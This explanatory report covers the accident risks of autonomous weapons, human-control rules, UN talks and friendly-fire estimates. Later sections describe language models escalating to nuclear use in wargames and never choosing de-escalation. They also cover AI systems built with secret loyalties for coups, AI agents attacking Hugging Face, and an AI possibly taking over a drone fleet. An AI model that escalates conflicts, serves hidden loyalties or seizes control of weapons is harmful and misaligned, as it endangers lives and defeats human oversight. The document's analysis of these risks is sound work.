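The Army relied more on automation with Patriot than the Navy did with Aegis. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and crews drilled routines instead of practising judgment, much as Hawley found after the 2003 shootdowns. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working properly.

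In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed a target that the system had misidentified. Semi-automatic mode did not prevent the mistake because the crew still trusted the system's classification.

The safety record doesn't show that the Navy's approach is better, though. The crew of the Aegis ship *Vincennes* killed far more people than the Patriot shootdowns did. Kahn and colleagues treat this as the opposite error, a bias against automation, because the crew acted against correct data from Aegis. The Army also had a better reason to rely on automation, since Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. With so few accidents and so many other differences, the comparison is more useful for understanding how each approach fails than for judging which is safer.

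The *Gettysburg* shot down a jet from its own side a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study. The ship's identification equipment was faulty, which the 1991 manual had warned could happen. But the manual also contained a dangerous rule. If time was short and no correct reply came, crews had to assume the contact was an enemy, even though the equipment might have failed.

### Does human judgment prevent wrongful attacks?

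In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier can consider the child's behaviour and the situation, but software only compares the image with patterns it has learned. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

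People also shoot the wrong targets, and Ramos gives an example from his own experience. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted enemy radio messages suggested that fighters were closing in on his platoon. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He thinks an AI system that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome.

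His case therefore supports keeping a person in the decision, but it doesn't show that a person alone is safer than a machine. People and software often make different mistakes, so an army could benefit from requiring both to agree before an attack. Suppose the software would wrongly attack 5 percent of friendly vehicles and a person 2 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 0.1 percent of the vehicles. But if the person went along with the software two-thirds of the time, as Holbrook's participants did with the robot, about 3.4 percent would be attacked, which is slightly better than the software alone but worse than the person alone.

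Asking the person to decide before seeing the software's answer may not be enough, because Holbrook's participants did that and still changed their minds. It would be safer to let either the person or the software block an attack, and to prevent the person from changing a "no" to a "yes" just because the software disagrees. The army would then miss more enemy targets.

### What the Pentagon and Ukraine require

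The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and how to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

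The directive's requirements for unintended engagements are more specific:

- Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.
- The design must minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures, and operators must be able to understand the controls.
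- The department must be able to disengage or deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.
- If a change such as new machine learning alters how the weapon operates, the testers must evaluate it again.

The requirement to stop or ask an operator is the most useful one here, because a weapon can stop without a communications link. But it works only if the weapon's software detects that something is wrong, and false satellite signals can prevent that. The original 2012 version also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not to pick new targets when communications failed.

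The directive does not set a maximum error rate, so officials decide how much testing is enough. Most offensive autonomous weapons need approval from the department's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. They need a second approval before entering service, from the heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

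The 2023 version of the directive was still the Pentagon's policy in the spring of 2026. Congress has made it harder to relax that policy quietly. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report on lethal autonomous weapons every year until the end of 2029, and tell Congress about any waiver.

The Pentagon now has fewer people to check weapons tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of what it did duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cut weakens oversight by people who are independent of those who want the weapon in service.

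Ukraine's stricter rule requires a person to verify the target, according to Small Wars Journal. That allows last-mile autonomy but rules out the "Terminator mode" that Kokhanovskyy described. If his account is true, the rule did not prevent the test, and it is hard to enforce on drones that leave so little evidence.

### The Geneva talks

International rules could make such requirements apply to more armies. On 4 September 2026, an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript, records the group's chair summarising them a week later. The elements require control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. They also call for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's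 life, and for people to be able to understand its expected effects in different circumstances.

Governments disagree about how much this requires of them. Turkey said the text sets no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", according to United Nations transcripts. Russia told the same follow-up session that each state should choose its own methods of control. Under interpretations like these, an army could comply even if no one were able to abort an attack.

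The text is also weaker than the August draft, which would have required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to a working paper by the ICRC (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Dropping the explicit reliability requirement is a serious loss for preventing accidents. The same convention sets numerical failure limits for mines, so governments can agree on such standards.

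The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system covers a "combination" of weapons and other components operating together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the combination may change from one attack to the next. Legal reviewers and safety testers would then have no fixed weapon to examine.

The convention's review conference then met from 16 to 20 November and ran into the following morning. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news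 site LB.ua, citing The Guardian.

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the members compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The expert group can recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, while campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because governments had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but they have not agreed to make it binding.

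Supporters could negotiate outside the consensus system, without Russia or the United States. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement quoted by A News. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the consensus system, but Russia, China and the United States never joined it.

New international rules will probably come too late for the weapons that armies field before 2030. Under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the protocols on blinding lasers, mines and leftover explosives each took between two and a half and three years to come into force after countries adopted them. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in 2031 and bind only the countries that joined it.

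## How much harm could these failures do by 2030?

A rough estimate of the expected number of autonomous strikes on friendly forces is N × f × p, where N is the number of autonomous attacks, f is the share made with friendly forces inside the weapon's search area, and p is the chance that the weapon then targets those forces.

Suppose armies make 100,000 autonomous attacks from 2027 to the end of 2030. If friendly forces are inside the search area in 2 percent of them, 2,000 attacks put those forces in danger. If the weapon targets them in 5 percent of those cases, 100 attacks hit them. All three inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

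### How many autonomous attacks?

The total number of drone attacks is the best-documented figure, because Ukraine's armed forces log their missions in DELTA, their battlefield software. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) gives the defence ministry's count of more than 3 million drone missions against enemy targets between March and 1 October, or about 5 million a year. The ministry's count of hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). At 5 million missions a year, Ukraine alone would make about 20 million drone attacks in four years, and 100,000 would be 0.5 percent of them.

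The number of autonomous attacks is much less certain. In March, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described military AI as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". Of the about 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, 10,000 were AI-enhanced, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). AI guidance has spread quickly since then, mostly as last-mile autonomy. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

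Ukraine's Hornet drone is closer to an offensive autonomous weapon. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes, who said Ukraine can launch hundreds of the drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. If Ukraine sent 100 a day without anyone approving the targets, it would pass 100,000 attacks in less than three years.

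Ukraine's records may not be enough to answer this question. Troops upload video of their strikes, specialists check it, and units earn points to spend on equipment. An attack by a drone without a radio link counts only if another drone films the result.

The total also depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition includes mines, and Ukrainian drones flew nearly 370,000 mine-laying missions between March and October. By that definition, armies may already have passed 100,000 autonomous weapons, although many mines never go off.

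### How many drones are armies buying?

A single-use drone can attack only once, so the number of attacks can't exceed the number of drones produced. Most of the drones in these figures are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. They are not autonomous weapons, but new software could make some of them autonomous.

Ukraine made 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). It plans to make 7 million drones of all kinds in 2026, more than 65 percent of them FPV drones, according to Charter 97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Times article. Its factories could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s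 Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), but actual output depends on funding.

By October, deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to make 1,000, as Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports.

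Estimates of Russian drone production differ by a factor of four or more, although both main estimates come from Ukrainian officials. Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026) says Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, citing Ukraine's defence ministry. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, citing Ukrainian intelligence.

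If Ukraine flies about 4.5 million FPV drones a year, Russia may fly between 2.3 and 3.5 million. This range is based on two reported ratios. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said his forces use 1.7 to 2 FPV drones for every Russian one, while Portal Obronny gives a ratio of 1.3 for strike drones.

The United States has far fewer. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program ordered about 30,000 small attack drones in its first round and planned to buy 60,000 in its second, with a goal of more than 200,000 by 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The department calls the drones "lethal, AI-enabled" (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*), but the AI could be limited to last-mile guidance.

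A later plan to buy about 300,000 drones for $1.1 billion looks optimistic. *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China* (Brest, 2026) puts the first two orders at $450 million for 90,000 drones. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance's 'More Complex' Phase 3* puts the next round at no less than $450 million for about 60,000 more. That would leave at most $200 million for the other 150,000, or about $1,300 each, compared with the $5,000 the Pentagon has been paying. The remaining money could plausibly buy 50,000 drones, which would bring the total to 200,000.

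Large purchases also don't mean many attacks. Travis Metz, who helps run the program, told Brest that the armed forces need hundreds of thousands of drones "just to train". Headline totals can also include defensive systems. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that one Pentagon office sent more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East in 2026, of which over 24,000 were defences against drones and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

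Less is known about China than about the other three. A company representative reportedly said the government had ordered more than a million drones for delivery by the end of 2026. VTM's *Čína si objednala ohromné množství sebevražedných dronů*, a Czech report of the claim, notes that Chinese officials have given no details. TechRadar puts Chinese output at about 2 million drones a year, but most are cheap civilian models.

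By 2030, armies could have enough drones for a million autonomous attacks. Whether they carry out that many depends mostly on whether they are fighting a large war and let software pick the targets.

### The share near friendly forces, and the chance of hitting them

The 2 percent share is an assumption, but an army could measure it. DELTA already collects position reports from Ukrainian units, so staff could check which friendly positions fall inside each drone's planned search area.

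The share would vary greatly with the mission. A Hornet hunting trucks 100 miles behind the front should meet almost no Ukrainian soldiers unless it strays. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert said that a system error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. A drone searching a treeline at the front has friendly troops nearby from the start.

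Suppose 80 percent of autonomous attacks take place far from the front, with friendly forces in the search area 0.1 percent of the time, and 20 percent take place near the front, with friendly forces in the search area 10 percent of the time. Friendly forces would then be in the search area in about 2 percent of all attacks. Of the 104 expected strikes on friendly forces, 100 come from the attacks near the front. An army that kept autonomous searches away from its own lines would expect about four strikes on friendly forces.

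The 5 percent chance of choosing a friend is the weakest input. If both armies drive the same trucks, the software can't tell them apart, and half the trucks in the area are friendly, the chance is about 50 percent. If every friendly truck carries a working beacon and enemy trucks are plentiful, it could be far below 1 percent. An army could estimate this chance by running the software on recorded footage. Ukraine has an archive of about five million annotated battlefield images, but the categories Averre lists are all military: tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and Russian drones. A useful test would also need footage or images of friendly and civilian vehicles.

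| Input | Low | Strikes | Illustrative case | High | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attacks (N) | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share near friendly forces (f) | 0.4% | 20 | 2% | 10% | 500 |
| Chance of choosing them (p) | 0.5% | 10 | 5% | 50% | 1,000 |

Each row changes one input and leaves the other two at their illustrative values. The result is 0.2 strikes with every input at its low value and 50,000 with every input at its high value.

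The three inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. If they are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 90 percent chance of falling within its range, the result has a 90 percent chance of falling between about 3 and 4,000. The average is around 1,000, well above the central estimate of 100, because a few very bad outcomes raise it.

Estimating casualties from the number of strikes requires another assumption. Ukraine's ministry says its 2 million hits in 2026 killed or seriously injured more than 320,000 Russian soldiers, or about one for every six hits, since many hits are on equipment. At that rate, 100 strikes would kill or seriously injure about 16 people on the weapon's own side. If every strike hit an occupied vehicle and killed or injured three people, the total would be 300. Either number would be terrible for the units involved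 but small in a war of this size.

Some of the harm would also happen without autonomy. If autonomous weapons hit their own side 100 times in 100,000 attacks, and pilots would have done so 60 times in the same attacks, autonomy would account for 40 of those strikes.

### Civilians

The risk to civilians can be estimated the same way, using the same number of attacks. Civilians are usually in the search area in a larger share of attacks than the army's own troops are, because an army can order its units to stay out of an area but can't be sure that families have left. The weapon may also be more likely to target civilians, because they have no IFF equipment and don't report their positions to the army.

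An army could cut its friendly-fire risk almost to zero by keeping autonomous drones away from its own lines, but this could increase the risk to civilians because it sends the drones towards roads and towns where people still live and work. The Hornets' targets, for example, include supply vehicles on the routes between Russia and Crimea, which civilians also use.

The formula also leaves out people harmed by the weapon who were not its chosen target. The Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently heading for a propane tank, so the three deaths there would not count as a wrong choice of target. A full estimate for civilians has to add crashes and explosions near valid targets. Unless armies confine these weapons to empty land or the sea, civilian victims will probably outnumber friendly ones, perhaps by a wide margin.

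### What limits the worst case

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that an uncontrolled physical weapon can do only limited harm because it needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They conclude that "a single rogue platform" resembles an industrial accident more than a catastrophic loss of control.

A quadcopter with one warhead and half an hour of battery life can't start a campaign of its own. A hundred thousand drones in storage can't either, because somebody has to charge, arm and launch them. The worst case therefore depends on how many faulty weapons an army launches before somebody notices the fault and stops the launches, and the size of the army's stockpile is a poor guide to it.

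The argument that fuel and maintenance needs limit the harm is weaker for a large swarm. Running out of fuel limits how long a failure lasts, but a swarm could do all its damage in the first ten minutes. Maintenance hardly matters for drones that destroy themselves when they attack. Dubber and Lazar's comparison concerns a single platform, while Scharre warns of potentially catastrophic consequences when many weapons fail together, so the two positions are compatible.

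Ukraine's mission count gives a rough upper limit. Three million attack missions in seven months is about 14,000 a day. If all those drones picked their own targets with the same software, and an overnight update introduced a flaw that the army took six hours to discover, it would have launched about 3,500 drones by then. If one in twenty had friendly forces within reach and attacked them, there would be about 175 attacks on friendly forces. If all 3,500 did, and each killed one person, 3,500 people would die.

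No army is publicly known to operate anything like this, and a commander would probably stop the launches after the first few reports. But industrial accidents can kill thousands of people, as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India did.

These limits could weaken if heavier weapons, which do more harm per failure, become autonomous. According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence reported in August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile. Ukrainian experts have also found this small computer in the wreckage of Russian drones. Finding the computer doesn't by itself show that the missile picks its own targets. Shared training data could also spread one flaw across several armies. Ukraine has given Denmark's defence AI centre and 12 British companies access to its platform for training military AI. If they all train on the same images, their weapons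 may make the same mistakes.

Limited supplies would not prevent a nuclear catastrophe, since one launch could be enough. Dubber and Lazar accept that nuclear weapons could cause one, but they point to physical controls, human overrides and nuclear-armed states' stated preference for keeping AI out of launch decisions. A small accidental strike could also lead to far more harm than the explosion itself if the other side treated it as deliberate and retaliated.

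They worry most about software that attacks computer networks. It can copy itself without fuel or ammunition, and they expect states to aim it at electricity, fuel and water supplies. They wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence of a fully autonomous military cyber agent in use. OpenAI's agents were not military, but their attack on Hugging Face a year later makes a military version easier to believe. If such an agent took over a drone fleet, the number of armed drones ready to launch would still limit the physical damage.

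### Putting a probability on it

At least one autonomous weapon will very likely strike its own side by the end of 2030 if armies make anything like 100,000 autonomous attacks, although the public may never hear of it. The chance of a disaster is very different. If strikes on a weapon's own side are independent and the expected number is λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). With three expected strikes, which is near the bottom of the likely range, that chance is 95 percent. Even with every input at its low value, it is about 18 percent.

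The formula does not give the probability that a single failure will kill hundreds of people on the weapon's own side. That probability depends on how often fleets share a dangerous flaw and how many drones are in the air when it appears. Past operations provide little evidence about either, because armies have hardly begun to use large autonomous swarms.

A forecaster could reasonably give 95 percent for "an autonomous weapon hits friendly forces by 2030" and less than 1 percent for "a swarm kills 1,000 of its own soldiers in a day". If both figures were quoted as "the risk that autonomous weapons turn on their own side", they would seem to contradict each other. A percentage is useful only if its author defines the event, the period and the weapons it covers. For a survey, readers also need to know who answered, since drone makers and campaigners against autonomous weapons may give very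 different answers. A figure without a stated method should carry no weight, because nobody can check it or update it when armies field more weapons.

Dubber and Lazar criticise AI safety researchers for multiplying conditional probabilities without an evidence-based model of how the harm would happen. Part of that criticism applies to the strike estimate. It is clear enough how the harm happens, but f and p are guesses, so 100 strikes should not be quoted as a forecast.

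## What are the longer-term dangers of autonomous weapons?

Most of the longer-term dangers come from weapons that work as intended, so better target recognition would do little to reduce them, though it would prevent many mistaken strikes. A government with accurate, obedient drones might go to war more readily, lose control of how fast a war escalates, or use the drones against its own population. A much more capable AI might also take control of the drones.

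Nobody can reliably predict when these dangers might become serious. Paul Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it might take several decades before war moves too fast for people to control. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The conditions that would make each danger serious could arise before 2030 or long after, so it is more useful to identify those conditions than to predict dates.

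### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons make going to war politically easier. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people, so it faces less opposition at home and can start or prolong a war that voters would otherwise reject. This makes it easier to win public support for invading a much weaker country. Between equally strong countries, it encourages small clashes that leaders expect to contain, and some of those will escalate.

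Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse as autonomous weapons improve. Their argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI or inaccurate weapons. They generously assume that autonomous weapons will harm no more civilians than human soldiers do.

Even if automation cut the average deaths per war by 40 percent, total deaths would rise if the number of wars grew by more than two-thirds. Automation might also change who dies. A country that can't kill an invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism and assassination, so some of the harm would fall on the invader's civilians.

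The argument's main weakness is that taking people out of danger can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Similarly, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players in wargames retaliated less for a downed drone than for a downed aircraft with a crew. Autonomous weapons could therefore cause more clashes but make each one less likely to escalate.

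Fear of casualties also restrains some governments much more than others. Russia has continued its invasion of Ukraine despite enormous losses. In a war between nuclear powers, leaders have to worry about their cities as well as their soldiers. The argument is most convincing for a democracy considering a limited attack on a weaker country. For years, the United States used remotely piloted drones to attack targets in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia without sending large ground forces.

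The same reasoning leads to an arms race. Scharre recalls Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asking how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made worse but faster decisions. Two governments might both prefer to keep people in the loop, yet each might automate for fear of being slower. Scharre doesn't think the outcome is fixed, because armies adopt what works in battle. If fast weapons waste ammunition on decoys, a slower army with better judgment could win.

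Export controls probably can't stop such a race. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a US limit on chip exports that was set at 4,800 trillion operations per second. A maker of drones that can swarm listed a requirement of only 100 trillion, which matches a small computer from the Jetson Orin family. Investigators found computers from the same family in the Zaporizhzhia drones.

War would become much easier to start only if machines could take and hold ground, since drones that can only bomb don't replace an army. In an early sign of this, The Decoder has reported that Ukraine captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. China and Russia have set 2028 to 2030 as target dates for starting to automate their forces on a large scale. But soldiers on both sides in Ukraine are still dying in large numbers, which shows that armies are far from fighting without them.

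Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that armies deploy autonomous weapons only where their own soldiers are also present. This would preserve the risk of losing soldiers, which discourages war, but it would be hard to explain to the families of soldiers whom a machine could have replaced.

### A war that moves faster than its leaders

Scharre fears a "flash war", in which two automated forces react to each other before anyone can intervene. Something similar happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive share prices down by about 9 percent, and most of the fall reversed within half an hour. Prices began to recover after an important futures market automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Nobody can impose a pause like that on two armies.

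Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict before people have time to intervene. Suppose a drone mistakes a patrol boat for an attacker and fires, and software on each side then answers every attack with one r times as large. After n replies, the latest attack is rⁿ times the size of the first. If r is 0.8, the attacks shrink to about a tenth of their original size after ten replies, however fast the software is. If r is 1.5, ten replies make them about 58 times as large. At one reply a day, the two governments would have ten days to talk and bring r below one, but at ten seconds per reply they would have less than two minutes.

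Real weapons are slower than share orders, which is the best reason to doubt that a flash war could spread along a whole front. A drone can take several minutes to reach its target, and both sides would run out of loaded weapons. A commander can also cap the force that software may use without approval, but this can't stop the other side's software from continuing. A flash war is more plausible between forces already within range of each other, such as warships in a narrow strait, or between programs that attack computer networks.

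Good caps are also hard to write. Scharre points out that a government can tell a soldier to defend himself but not to start a war, and trust him to work out what that means in a given situation. Scharre is less confident that software would understand the consequences in the same way.

Nuclear forces are the gravest case because one mistaken exchange could kill millions of people. Still, there are reasonable arguments for using AI in them. Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and better software could detect a launch sooner or expose a false alarm. Governments also want nuclear weapons to always work when the leader gives a valid order and never go off without one, and Scharre accepts that automation might help with both.

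He worries about cases like that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction, whereas a simple automatic system would have followed its rules.

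Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models know a lot about nuclear strategy and might reason much as Petrov did. This is fair, and a current model would probably recognise a five-missile first strike as odd. But accounts of Petrov's decision are widely available in the kind of text that companies use to train these models, and the next false alarm may look quite different.

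### Language models in wargames

Researchers have used wargames to test whether language models would calm a crisis or make it worse. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated a world of eight imaginary nations. In each run, copies of one model controlled all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

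None of the models significantly reduced tensions over the 14 days in any situation. Even from the neutral start, GPT-3.5's score on the researchers' escalation scale more than doubled. Nuclear strikes made up only 0.21 percent of its actions in those games, but with eight nations acting every day, this averaged 1.2 strikes per game. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7 percent of its actions, and one stated reason was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

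These models are now obsolete, but newer ones have not been reliably more cautious. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

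Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its own copy.

| Highest level reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first row may slightly overstate actual use, because it also counts any model that went straight to a strategic threat. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, although the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose strategic war deliberately.

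Two other results matter more for a flash war. After one side made a nuclear threat or took some other nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. And no model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options, even when losing. In the simple formula, r was often above one.

GPT-5.2 also escalated much more under a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight with one. An army that tested it only in crises without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious.

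We can't predict from these games how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The setup rewarded winning, and Payne gave the leaders personalities, describing one as unpredictable. No humans played the same 21 games for comparison, although Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames have tended to be more cautious than the models.

A larger test found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on many versions of 151 short scenarios, asking each question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but was also the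 most likely to recommend no escalation.

Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 1.9 percent chance on each of 16 independent turns compounds to about 26 percent per game. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent observed in the games, so the pressure of a continuing contest, or the way the games were set up, probably accounts for much of the rest.

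The inconsistency of the answers may be a bigger problem for an army than their average. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, so an officer who asked five times would usually get at least two different recommendations. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues don't treat any answer as correct, and different countries may have good reasons to act differently. But a model that gives different answers to the same question is a poor basis for a decision about nuclear weapons.

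Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises don't cover software that prepares the assessments and options leaders choose from. Payne also cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that suggest automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. If so, a government that wanted to frighten an enemy would have a reason to automate its threats.

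A flash war could happen only if both sides let software authorise counterattacks without a person's approval. Air defences have had automatic modes since the 1980s, and language models have begun to help military staff draft plans. There is no public sign that any army has let a language model order retaliation.

### An army with nobody to refuse

Autonomous weapons could also obey every order and still threaten the citizens they were built to protect. If a president orders a swarm to attack protesters and it does, the weapons haven't malfunctioned, so a test for faults would find nothing wrong.

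Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but the commandos they expected to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. Refusal doesn't always stop the use of force. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators, but the army removed him and other commanders carried out the order.

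Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom is 90 percent likely to cooperate. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 percent. If automation reduces the number needed to five, the chance rises to 59 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people generally has fewer chances to fail.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the fullest version of this case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Their forum summary, *AI-enabled coups*, names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that established democracies are also at risk.

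They identify three ways such AI could help a small group. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others believe is safe, much like the hidden triggers researchers have put into image-recognition software. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, so nobody else could match their planning or cyberattacks.

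Amodei's essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also lists fully autonomous swarms among the tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, along with mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic AI advisers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He wants democracies to use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That exception is hard to apply to weapons, because a government can use the same swarm to defend a border or to surround a parliament.

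The most serious objection is that a ruler with automated weapons would still depend on people, though on different ones. Drones need technicians to charge, arm and repair them, and those technicians could refuse or sabotage the weapons. A swarm can kill demonstrators, but the ruler would still need people to collect taxes and run hospitals. Other parts of the army would have drones too, and might fight back.

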